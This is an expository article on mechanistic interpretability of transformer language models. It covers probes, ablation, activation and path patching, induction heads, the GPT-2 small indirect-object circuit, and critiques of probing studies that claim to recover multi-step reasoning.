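# Reasoning circuits in transformers and what probe accuracy can show about them

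## Transformers, circuits and probes

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text, and almost all of them are transformers. Training sets a transformer's weights, often billions of them, but nobody specifies the procedure those weights carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure from the weights and from the activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. Some of them look for reasoning circuits, which are small sets of connected components that compute the intermediate steps of an inference. They often start with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a chosen variable from the activations. Researchers have disagreed since the late 2010s about how strongly a probe's success supports the existence of a circuit.

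The correct continuation of the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" is Austin. The obvious way to reach it has two steps: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas is the intermediate value, a result that a correct step-by-step solution needs before the final answer, and it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers call such questions two-hop questions and build large sets of them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), for instance, uses 100 such prompts, half about US states and half about other countries, each with its intermediate value recorded (Birmingham, Alabama, Montgomery; Toronto, Canada, Ottawa). The Dallas prompt became well known when researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models processed it.

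### Inside a transformer

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because all layers communicate through it and it does no processing itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

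A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Write $x_i^l$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$. Leaving out a normalisation step that rescales each part's input, the update is

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h} A^{l,h}\big(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}\big) + M^{l}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{l}\big),$$

where $A^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$, $M^l$ is the output of the MLP, and $\tilde{x}_i^l$ is the stream once the heads have added their share.

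An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. For each position $j$ up to the current position $i$, it computes a weight $a_{i,j}$, with the weights summing to one, and it outputs $\sum_j a_{i,j} W_{OV}\, x_j^{l-1}$. The weights determine which positions the head reads from, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it reads there and how it writes the result. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents a common interpretation of the MLP as a memory lookup, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second holds what to add when a pattern occurs. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final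 position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities for the next token.

Only attention heads move information between positions, so information about Dallas must pass through at least one head to reach the word "is", where the model makes its prediction. Several routes could produce the same output. MLPs at the Dallas token might add a vector that encodes Texas, which a head then carries to "is", where later layers turn it into Austin. Or a head might carry the city's identity to "is", where later layers look up both the state and its capital.

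### Circuits

Ferrando and colleagues define a circuit as a subset of a model's components that interact to solve a task. Someone claiming to have found a circuit in the Dallas case would have to name the heads and MLPs involved and the connections between them, and say what passes along each connection. The usual measure of such a claim is faithfulness, which is how closely the proposed circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled. The best-known early circuit in transformers uses the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. A reasoning circuit has to do more than copy, because the prompt does not contain the value that the second step works on. Some authors use "circuit" more loosely, to mean a whole block of layers.

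### Latent reasoning and chain of thought

A model can also answer the Dallas question by writing "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." Reasoning steps that a model writes out before its answer are called a chain of thought. Each written token goes back in as input, so after the model writes "Texas", the second step starts from that text and the question in effect becomes a one-hop question. In latent reasoning, the intermediate steps stay in the activations. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) reports that a written token conveys about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers has room for 40,960. A model need not use all of that capacity. Unlike written reasoning, latent reasoning is also limited by the model's fixed number of layers, because a step that depends on Texas has to happen in a later layer than the step that produced Texas.

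A model can reason in its hidden states and in written steps at the same time. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews evidence that hidden states often carry a decisive part of the computation before the written steps show it. A model that must answer without written reasoning is a cleaner case for circuit research, and models have become much better at this. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions this way, against 9.7% and 3.9% for the older GPT-4. Part of the gain came from adding a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after each question, which gave the model extra positions to compute at. This alone raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%.

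A right answer does not show that the model used the intermediate value. Dallas and Austin often appear together in text, so a model could associate them directly. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, treat this as a main obstacle to measuring latent reasoning, and they drop any question whose first entity and answer may have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) uses a stricter test, training models on invented facts that no shortcut can link. These models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, though they could succeed when one of the two was a natural fact. Because accuracy alone does not identify the mechanism, researchers examine the activations.

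### Probes

Belinkov (2021) describes the general scheme in *Probing Classifiers*. A trained model $f$ stays fixed. A second, much smaller model $g$ takes $f$'s activations at some layer and learns from labelled examples to predict a property $z$ of the input. If $g$ does well on examples it did not train on, $z$ is decodable from that layer.

Most probes in this literature are linear. For a variable with $K$ possible values, the probe computes

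$$z = W x_i^{l} + b,$$

a vector of $K$ scores, and its prediction is the value with the highest score. To look for Texas one would run the model on prompts about hundreds of American cities, save the residual stream at one position and one layer, label each saved vector with the right state, and fit $W$ and $b$. Repeating this at every layer and position gives a map of where the state is readable.

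The accuracy figures on such a map need a baseline for comparison. Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 would be high or low, and the answer depends on the baseline. This could be the accuracy from always guessing the most common label, or from probing a network with random weights, from which probes can often extract a surprising amount of information. Accuracy also depends on which variable the probe is trained to predict. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75%. Probes on the same model for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The model did encode the board, but in a form that the first choice of labels missed, so a failed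 probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a piece of information.

### Ablation, patching and sparse autoencoders

Probes read a model's activations without changing them, so to find out whether a component or direction matters, researchers change it and observe the output. Ablation removes its contribution. Researchers can set a head's output to zero or to its average over many prompts, or delete a single unit direction $u$ from the residual stream by replacing $x$ with $x - (u^{\top}x)\,u$. If the model stops answering "Austin", the removed component or direction was probably needed. This is not certain, because zeroing a component can put later layers into a state that never occurs in normal operation, and the drop in accuracy then partly measures general damage.

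Activation patching replaces an activation instead of deleting it. For example, a researcher runs the model on the Los Angeles version of the prompt, saves one activation, and puts it in the same place during the Dallas run. If the answer moves from Austin towards Sacramento, the activation at that place carries information that differs between the two prompts and that the model uses. The test doesn't identify that information, because patching the whole vector transfers the city along with the state. Path patching restricts the replacement to the connection between two chosen components, so the receiving component receives the Los Angeles value while everything else receives the Dallas one. Ferrando and colleagues note that, with all these methods, later components sometimes compensate for a change upstream and hide its effect.

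A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no variable chosen in advance. It is a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Given an activation $x$, it computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $h$ has more entries than $x$, and training rewards both an accurate copy $\hat{x}$ and small, mostly zero entries in $h$. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a feature. Researchers label features by looking at the texts that activate them, and might find one that responds to mentions of Texas. The copy is imperfect, and a feature with a clear label is not guaranteed to have any effect on the output, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points out.

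### From a readable value to a circuit

A good deal of work on latent reasoning relies on an argument of this shape:

1. A probe reads an intermediate value, such as Texas, at some layer.
2. A correct solution needs that value.
3. Therefore the model computes the value at that layer and uses it, through a circuit, to reach the answer.

Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, describes the first half of the argument as standard practice in probing studies, which read the state where the answer begins and take a successful probe as evidence that the model computed the value. Belinkov finds the second half in early probing work, which largely assumed that a model uses the information a probe discovers. Step 2 needs care because it is a fact about the task, and a model that has simply linked Dallas to Austin can solve the task without Texas. Even if such shortcuts are excluded,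 the conclusion can still fail in four ways.

The probe may have learned the task itself. If its training set includes both Dallas and Houston, the activations need only identify the city, because the probe can store each city's state in its own weights. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) restates the general point that a probe can score highly by memorising word identities. The usual check, which Belinkov credits to John Hewitt and Percy Liang, is to give each word a random label and retrain the probe. If the probe also does well on the random labels, it can memorise so much that its accuracy is little evidence about the model.

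Testing on cities left out of the probe's training data rules out the plain lookup table, but the value could still be a trace of the input or its wording. Suppose a prompt contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the residual stream holds a linear copy of each, so that $u^{\top}x = a$ and $v^{\top}x = b$. Then $(u+v)^{\top}x = a+b$, and a linear probe can read the sum perfectly even if the model has never added the numbers. Such traces seem to be common. Every token that Shalev Merin varied left one at the end of the prompt, including a colour word irrelevant to the question. Similarly, if all the addition problems in a dataset contain "more" and all the subtraction problems contain "took", a probe can pick up the wording and appear to have found the operation.

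A model can also represent a value without using it. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a model forms a representation from the claim that its later computation uses it, two claims that the literature often conflates. Probe accuracy is evidence only for the first, because probe training uses the activations and labels but not the model's own answers. Next-token training also gives the model no direct incentive to remove information that doesn't hurt its predictions. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) built a small case where the correct variables are known. They found that nesting depth was decodable, but deleting its direction barely affected the model's predictions.

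Finally, the place where a value is readable need not be the place where the model computes it. This follows from the layer update. Write $c_i^k$ for everything that layer $k$ adds at position $i$. The probe's scores at layer $l$ are then

$$W x_i^{l} + b = W x_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{l} W c_i^{k} + b,$$

and the probe sees only the total. A vector for Texas that layer 5 wrote is still there at layer 20 unless, as Elhage and colleagues put it, another layer actively deletes it. Attention heads blur the picture further by copying values across positions, so a sharp rise in accuracy at one layer may mark an arrival, with the computation done earlier and at another token. In Shalev Merin's two-hop prompts about countries, a probe-like readout recovers the country almost perfectly at the last token from layer 12 on, yet swapping the whole vector there has no effect on the answer through layer 20,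 while the same swap at the city's name usually changes it.

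## Induction heads and the first circuits

The researchers who found the first circuits started from a network's weights and tried to work out what procedure those weights implement, whereas a probing study starts from a variable and looks for it in the activations. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) set out this circuits approach for image-recognition networks. It claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect those features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. A group at Anthropic that included Olah then applied the approach to transformers.

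### How an induction head works

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with one or two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Without MLPs, the scores for the next token are a linear function of the input tokens once the attention weights are fixed, so one can multiply the matrices together and inspect the result.

The weights of a head split into a part that decides where to attend and a part, the matrix $W_{OV}$, that decides what to copy. The attention weight from position $i$ to an earlier position $j$ is

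$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j\big), \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K,$$

where softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The vector $W_Q x_i$ is the query, which encodes what the head is looking for, and $W_K x_j$ is the key, which encodes what position $j$ has to offer.

In a one-layer model, this split produces visible errors. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its attention depends only on "keep" and the current word ("in" or "at"), while its effect on the output depends only on "keep" and the next word ("mind" or "bay").

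With two layers, a model can do better. Suppose the text contains a token A followed by B, and later A again, as when "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a story and the model has just read a second "Mrs". The circuit then works as follows:

1. At B's position, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and adds a vector that encodes A. The residual stream there now holds B together with the information that A came before it.
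2. At the second A, a head in the second layer forms a query that encodes A. Its $W_{QK}$ compares this query with what the first-layer head wrote at every earlier position. The match is at B, so the head attends to B.
3. Its $W_{OV}$ reads B's identity and adds a vector that raises B's score as the next token.

The second-layer head is the induction head. It depends entirely on the previous-token head in the layer below. Elhage and colleagues call this link K-composition because one head's output becomes part of another head's key. A normal one-layer model can't implement the circuit, since its key at B's position encodes only B and that position.

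A probe trained at B's position could probably recover A, but Elhage and colleagues also identified the head that writes A there and the matrix that reads it.

The first of their two tests of this account used only the weights. If a head copies, attending to a token should raise that token's own score, so the matrix that maps attended tokens to output scores should have mostly positive eigenvalues. The matrix that matches the query against the shifted key should too. All the induction heads scored near the maximum for positive eigenvalues on both matrices. The prediction could have failed, because the researchers had picked these heads by how strongly they connect to the first layer, which does not determine the sign of the eigenvalues. They still don't treat positive eigenvalues as proof of copying, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores.

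The second test used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help with such text, but the heads still attended to the right places. A later correction fixed a bug in the code behind one diagram, which changed one detail of the account. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

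### In-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made the much broader claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. The paper measured it as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

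Olsson and colleagues could not work from the weights in large models with MLPs, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the score of the token it attends to. More than one mechanism can satisfy this definition. In GPT-2, they saw evidence of a second one, in which an earlier head copies the position of the current token's earlier occurrence and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

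Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Every model with more than one layer acquired most of its in-context learning in a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Before the window, the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats easier to predict than the 50th (a nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms). After it, the difference stayed at about 0.4 nats, both in tiny models and in one with 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in the same window, where the training curve also has a bump. Olsson and colleagues call this a phase change, and one-layer models did not go through it.

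Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so the researchers also intervened on the architecture. They let each head $h$ mix the key at each position with the key from the position before,

$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h,$$

where training sets $\alpha^h$ and the function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between zero and one. This does the previous-token head's job for free. One-layer models with the change now showed the sudden improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. In a third experiment the researchers ablated heads in small trained models. Almost all the in-context learning in the small attention-only models turned out to come from induction heads.

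"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" has no ablations for its full-scale models. It gives examples instead, such as heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that copy random sequences and also do something more abstract. One of these heads processed a list of invented items in which a month and an animal are labeled 0, a month and a fruit are labeled 1, and so on. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category.

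The table gives Olsson and colleagues' own ratings of how well each line of evidence supports the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

| Line of evidence | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same point in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| A changed architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
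| Ablating induction heads | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Copying heads also match abstract patterns | None | None | Plausibility |
| The mechanism, read from the weights | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Similar measurements at every size | None | None | Analogy |

The ablation evidence therefore covers only models with up to six layers. For larger models, Olsson and colleagues raise an alternative explanation, that the phase change may be when a model first learns to combine heads across layers, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so changes that appear to happen at the same time are weaker evidence of a connection.

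Later work strengthened the evidence from small models. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer's loss on a narrow in-context task dropped suddenly as induction heads formed in its second layer. Cutting the direct route from first-layer heads to the output then lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so the model was relying on its second layer. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In their experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the induction head, and the time it took to emerge grew with the square of the context length.

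Later evidence gave less support to the claim about large models. Many people use "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, which is narrower than a falling loss. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured this few-shot accuracy in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the correct answer's probability recovered.

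Induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlap. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both measures. But the scores are correlated, and a typical function-vector head is around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. This correlation affects ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads without sparing the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy fell by more than it did after removing random heads, which agrees with earlier studies. When they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random ones in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy sharply. On Olsson and colleagues' loss measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million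 parameters, although the gap shrank with model size.

These findings do not contradict the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described, and induction heads do contribute to the falling loss. But they are not the main driver of few-shot learning in larger models, and the effect attributed to them in earlier ablations came from function-vector heads, which resemble them. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started out with high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they did not test this by blocking induction heads during training.

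### Choosing the right name in GPT-2 small

An induction circuit needs only two heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attempted a much larger analysis, a full account of how an ordinary pretrained model does one language task. They studied GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that has 12 layers of 12 heads. The task is indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

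Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, the model's score for Mary minus its score for John. This difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a benchmark, reports an accuracy of about 80%, probably because there the right name must also score higher than every other word.

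To find the circuit they introduced path patching and worked backwards from the output. Each use of the method tests whether one head directly affects a chosen receiver, which can be the final scores or the query, key or value input of another head:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again. Hold every head at its original output except the one under test, which gets its output from the version with unrelated names. Let the MLPs recompute.
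3. Save what the receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the original prompt a last time with only the receiver's input replaced, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in logit difference.

The second step freezes all the other heads, so the test head can affect the receiver only directly or through MLPs. Ordinary activation patching would also count effects that pass through a third head.

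With the final scores as receiver, three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) stood out as raising the logit difference. Wang and colleagues found that these heads put 59% of their attention on the correct name on average. To check whether the heads copy names in general, they passed the residual stream at a name's position through each head's $W_{OV}$ and on to the output scores. The same name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called these three heads name movers and made their queries the next receiver, which led to four more heads. They continued this way until they had 26 heads in seven classes.

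| Class | Heads | Where it attends | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | From the token after the first "John" back to that "John" | Record that John came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that John is repeated, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | From the second "John" to the token after the first | Send the same signal by another route |
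| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | From the last token to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from John |
| Name movers | 3 | From the last token to "Mary" | Copy Mary to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | From the last token to the names | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Varies from head to head | Take over if the name movers are removed |

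In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to where "John" first appeared. The induction heads do not copy the token after the first "John", which is "went" and would not help the model predict the end of the sentence. Someone who identified these heads on random sequences and assumed they did the same thing here would get the circuit wrong.

Wang and colleagues also worked out what the S-inhibition heads send. The message could be John's name, or it could be the position where John first stands. They built prompts in which the two come apart, for instance by swapping the order of the first two names, and patched the heads' outputs from those prompts into the original run. The logit difference was close to

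$$2.31\,S_{\mathrm{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\mathrm{tok}},$$

where each variable is 1 if that signal is the original one and −1 if it is inverted, and $S_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is 0 if the name is a random one. With both inverted, the measured value was −3.16, so the model chose John about as firmly as it had chosen Mary before. The heads send both signals, and position counts for more than twice as much as the name.

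### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A list of heads with plausible roles may still omit important heads or include some that contribute nothing. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for these errors. In what follows, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F(S)$ is the average logit difference when only the heads in a set $S$ run normally. Every other head outputs its average over sentences that have the same template but three unrelated names. This averaging removes information about which name was repeated but preserves the grammar.

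A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. For the 26-head circuit, this gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference.

A faithful circuit can still miss half the mechanism. Imagine a model with two separate circuits for the same task, either of which is sufficient. One of them alone would pass the faithfulness test. GPT-2 small turned out to have some of this redundancy: when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Completeness therefore requires that the circuit and the model stay alike under damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

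$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small. Nobody can check every subset of 26 heads at each position, so they sampled. Random subsets and whole classes gave small gaps. A greedy search that picked $K$ step by step to make the gap as large as possible found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. By this test the circuit is incomplete.

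Minimality asks whether every head $v$ in the circuit matters. For each $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that

$$\big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

is large. Removing other heads first is necessary because a redundant head shows its effect only when its substitutes are gone. Every head passed, but the threshold was low, at 1% of the original logit difference.

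Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit from 13 of the heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but removing whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete. This suggests that faithfulness alone can favor the worse explanation, and later researchers have raised further doubts about faithfulness scores.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that if GPT-2 small rules out John because his name is repeated, repeating Mary's name should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the prompts, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

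They also did not intervene on MLPs while tracing the circuit, although in a separate check the model failed at the task when they removed every MLP after the first. They could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

### The same task in a model trained on nothing else

Knowing a correct procedure for a task is not enough to predict how a network will carry it out. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers without MLPs on a simplified version of the name task. Each input contained two names from a set of six, then one of the two again, then a marker where the model had to output the other name.

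A single layer with one head failed because it attended to the two names about equally and copied both, giving each a probability of about one half. A single layer with two heads and the same number of parameters scored 100%. Adhikari compared each head's output with directions built from the two names' vectors. The first head wrote mainly along their sum, and the second wrote mainly along their difference, correct minus incorrect, though its output also had a part along the sum. When the two outputs add up in the residual stream, the incorrect name roughly cancels and the correct one remains.

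Training a model with one head in each of two layers produced yet another solution, in which the second head depends on the first. Adhikari removed the first head's output from the second head's query, value and key inputs, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the query, about 93% for the value and about 27% for the key.

Three transformers that pick the right name do it in three ways, and only GPT-2 small's solution needs dozens of heads. This fits poorly with the idea that similar circuits recur across models. Adhikari's explanation is that a model trained on general text develops more complicated circuits because it has to handle many tasks. That is plausible but untested, since the models also differ in size, vocabulary and whether they have MLPs. The two-head circuit's perfect score does not show that it would work on a new sequence, because the task has only 60 different sequences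 and every training batch contained all of them.

### Why researchers went on to look for reasoning

These results made reasoning look like a reasonable next target. Both circuits combine heads across layers, and in both, an early step produces an intermediate result that a later step needs. In the name task, this result is the fact that John is repeated, together with John's position. It plays roughly the same role as Texas in the Dallas question, and Wang and colleagues found it by intervening on a model that nobody had built for the task. Induction also works on arbitrary tokens, which makes it look more like a rule than a memorised table. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) report that many regard induction as a "fundamental building block of in-context learning and emergent reasoning capabilities".

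These circuits are still far from multi-step reasoning. An induction head does only one lookup. To follow a chain from A to B and from B to C, a model has to use the result of the first lookup as the query for the second. Researchers later found "deduction heads" doing roughly this in small trained transformers. The induction and name-task circuits also both end by copying a token that is already in the prompt, and the intermediate results in the name task are facts about the prompt itself, such as which name occurs twice.

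The Dallas question contains nothing for such circuits to copy, so the model has to supply both Texas and Austin from what it learned in training. If MLPs act as a memory, as is commonly thought, they hold much of that knowledge. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of their models, even though these layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Wang and colleagues did not trace what the MLPs contribute.

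## Probing studies that infer a reasoning process

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit for one narrow task in one small model. To study multi-step reasoning, many researchers use a quicker method. They work out which steps a correct solution needs, then use probes to look for those steps inside the model. The argument that the model follows these steps is strongest when a probe recovers several steps and their order, when the probe fails on models that cannot do the task, and when removing related components makes the model fail too. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) reported all three results in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*.

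### A reasoning tree read from attention

Hou and colleagues wanted to know whether language models reason step by step or recall memorised answers. They describe a correct solution as a tree. In their simplest task, a model sees 16 numbers in random order and must output the $k$-th smallest. The tree's leaves are the $k$ smallest numbers, and its root is the largest of these, which is the answer.

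Their probe, MechanisticProbe, reads attention weights instead of the residual stream. A model has a weight for every pair of positions in every head, far too many for a simple probe. Hou and colleagues therefore kept only the weights from the last position, where the model makes its prediction, and averaged them over the heads in each layer. In GPT-2, this leaves 12 values for each number in the list, one per layer. The probe then recovers the tree in two classification steps:

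1. It decides which numbers belong to the tree at all.
2. It decides the height of each of these numbers, which separates the root from the leaves.

Both steps use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the label of the most similar training examples. Hou and colleagues scored each step by its F1, a measure of accuracy that counts false alarms as well as misses, and compared this with the F1 from a randomly initialised copy of the model:

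$$S = \frac{F_{\text{model}} - F_{\text{random}}}{1 - F_{\text{random}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the trained model's attention is no more informative than a random model's, and a score of 1 means the probe makes no errors. For $k=2$, the probe's F1 on the first step was 0.968 for GPT-2 trained on the task and 0.486 for a random GPT-2, so $S = 0.482/0.514 \approx 0.94$.

Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 on this task for each $k$ from 1 to 8. They also tested Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA on two sets of questions in ordinary language. In ProofWriter, the model must decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) consists of school science questions. For both sets, they pooled the attention over the words of each statement and dropped the layers whose attention LLaMA did not need. The table gives the results as percentages.

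| Task | Model | Model's accuracy | Selecting score | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k$-th smallest | GPT-2, fine-tuned | 91–100 | 77–94 | 88–98 |
| $k$-th smallest | GPT-2, not fine-tuned | 0 | 6–26 | under 1–21 |
| ProofWriter, 4 statements | LLaMA, four worked examples | 95 | 45 | 93 |
| ProofWriter, 24 statements | LLaMA, four worked examples | 86 | 9 | 80 |
| ProofWriter, 24 statements | LLaMA, fine-tuned | 100 | 17 | 94 |
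| ARC, trees of depth one | LLaMA, four worked examples | 56 | 97 | 62 |
| ARC, trees of depth two | LLaMA, four worked examples | 55 | 96 | 53 |

The same probing method gave sharply different results on the two versions of GPT-2, so the difference must come from the models. The steps also appeared in the expected order. A probe given only the lower layers of the fine-tuned GPT-2 could already select the $k$ smallest numbers, but it needed the first ten layers to reliably pick out the $k$-th among them. On lists of 64 numbers with $k$ up to 32, the model's accuracy fell to about 15%. The ordering score reached zero at around $k=20$ while the selecting score stayed above 30, as expected if the model worked in two steps and the second failed first.

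Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a model can encode information without using it, so they also removed attention heads from the fine-tuned GPT-2. For each head, they measured how narrowly its attention focused on numbers of a particular rank, such as the third smallest, and, separately, on particular positions in the list. Removing the 10% of heads most focused on rank caused a large drop in accuracy, while removing the 40% most focused on position made little difference. They conclude that the probe scores and the model's performance are causally related and that the model reasons along the tree.

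This claim is stronger than the experiment supports. Any method of finding the $k$-th smallest number needs components that respond to size, whether it works in one step or two, so damage from removing them is not evidence for the tree over other procedures. Hou and colleagues also did not measure how much the removals changed the probe's scores. They inferred a change because the tree depends on the numbers' size and not on their position. They ran this test only on GPT-2. For LLaMA, they report correlations instead. Across 2,048 random samples of ProofWriter questions, accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the ordering score and 0.27 with the selecting score.

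### Averaged heads and shallow trees

Averaging over heads makes it impossible to identify a circuit. The mean attention to a number can rise because one head attends to it strongly or because all 12 heads in the layer attend to it slightly more, which would be different mechanisms. In GPT-2's circuit for names, such an average would merge name movers with negative name movers, which both attend to names but have opposite effects on the output. Hou and colleagues list the averaging as a limitation, since heads can have different functions. The probe also ignores $W_{OV}$, which determines what each head copies from the positions it attends to.

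The ordering result for GPT-2 also has a simpler explanation. To output the answer, the model needs that number's identity at the last position, and a head that copies it there has to attend to the number. High attention to the answer in the upper layers may therefore mean that heads are copying a number the model has already selected, possibly at another position. Hou and colleagues checked the other positions in one special case with $k=2$. Most attended to the two relevant numbers in the lower layers and to the answer in the upper ones, so the model could be selecting the answer at those positions too.

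Hou and colleagues used only ProofWriter trees of depth zero or one, which make up 70% of the data, because deeper trees are ambiguous. Suppose Erin is cold, cold people are rough, and rough people are white. One can first infer that Erin is rough, or first combine the two rules into "cold people are white". Both routes show that Erin is white, and nobody knows which one LLaMA takes. Excluding deeper trees made the labels reliable, but it also removed the problems in which a model needs an intermediate value such as "Erin is rough". In a problem of depth one, the model applies a single rule to facts in the prompt, and the result is the answer.

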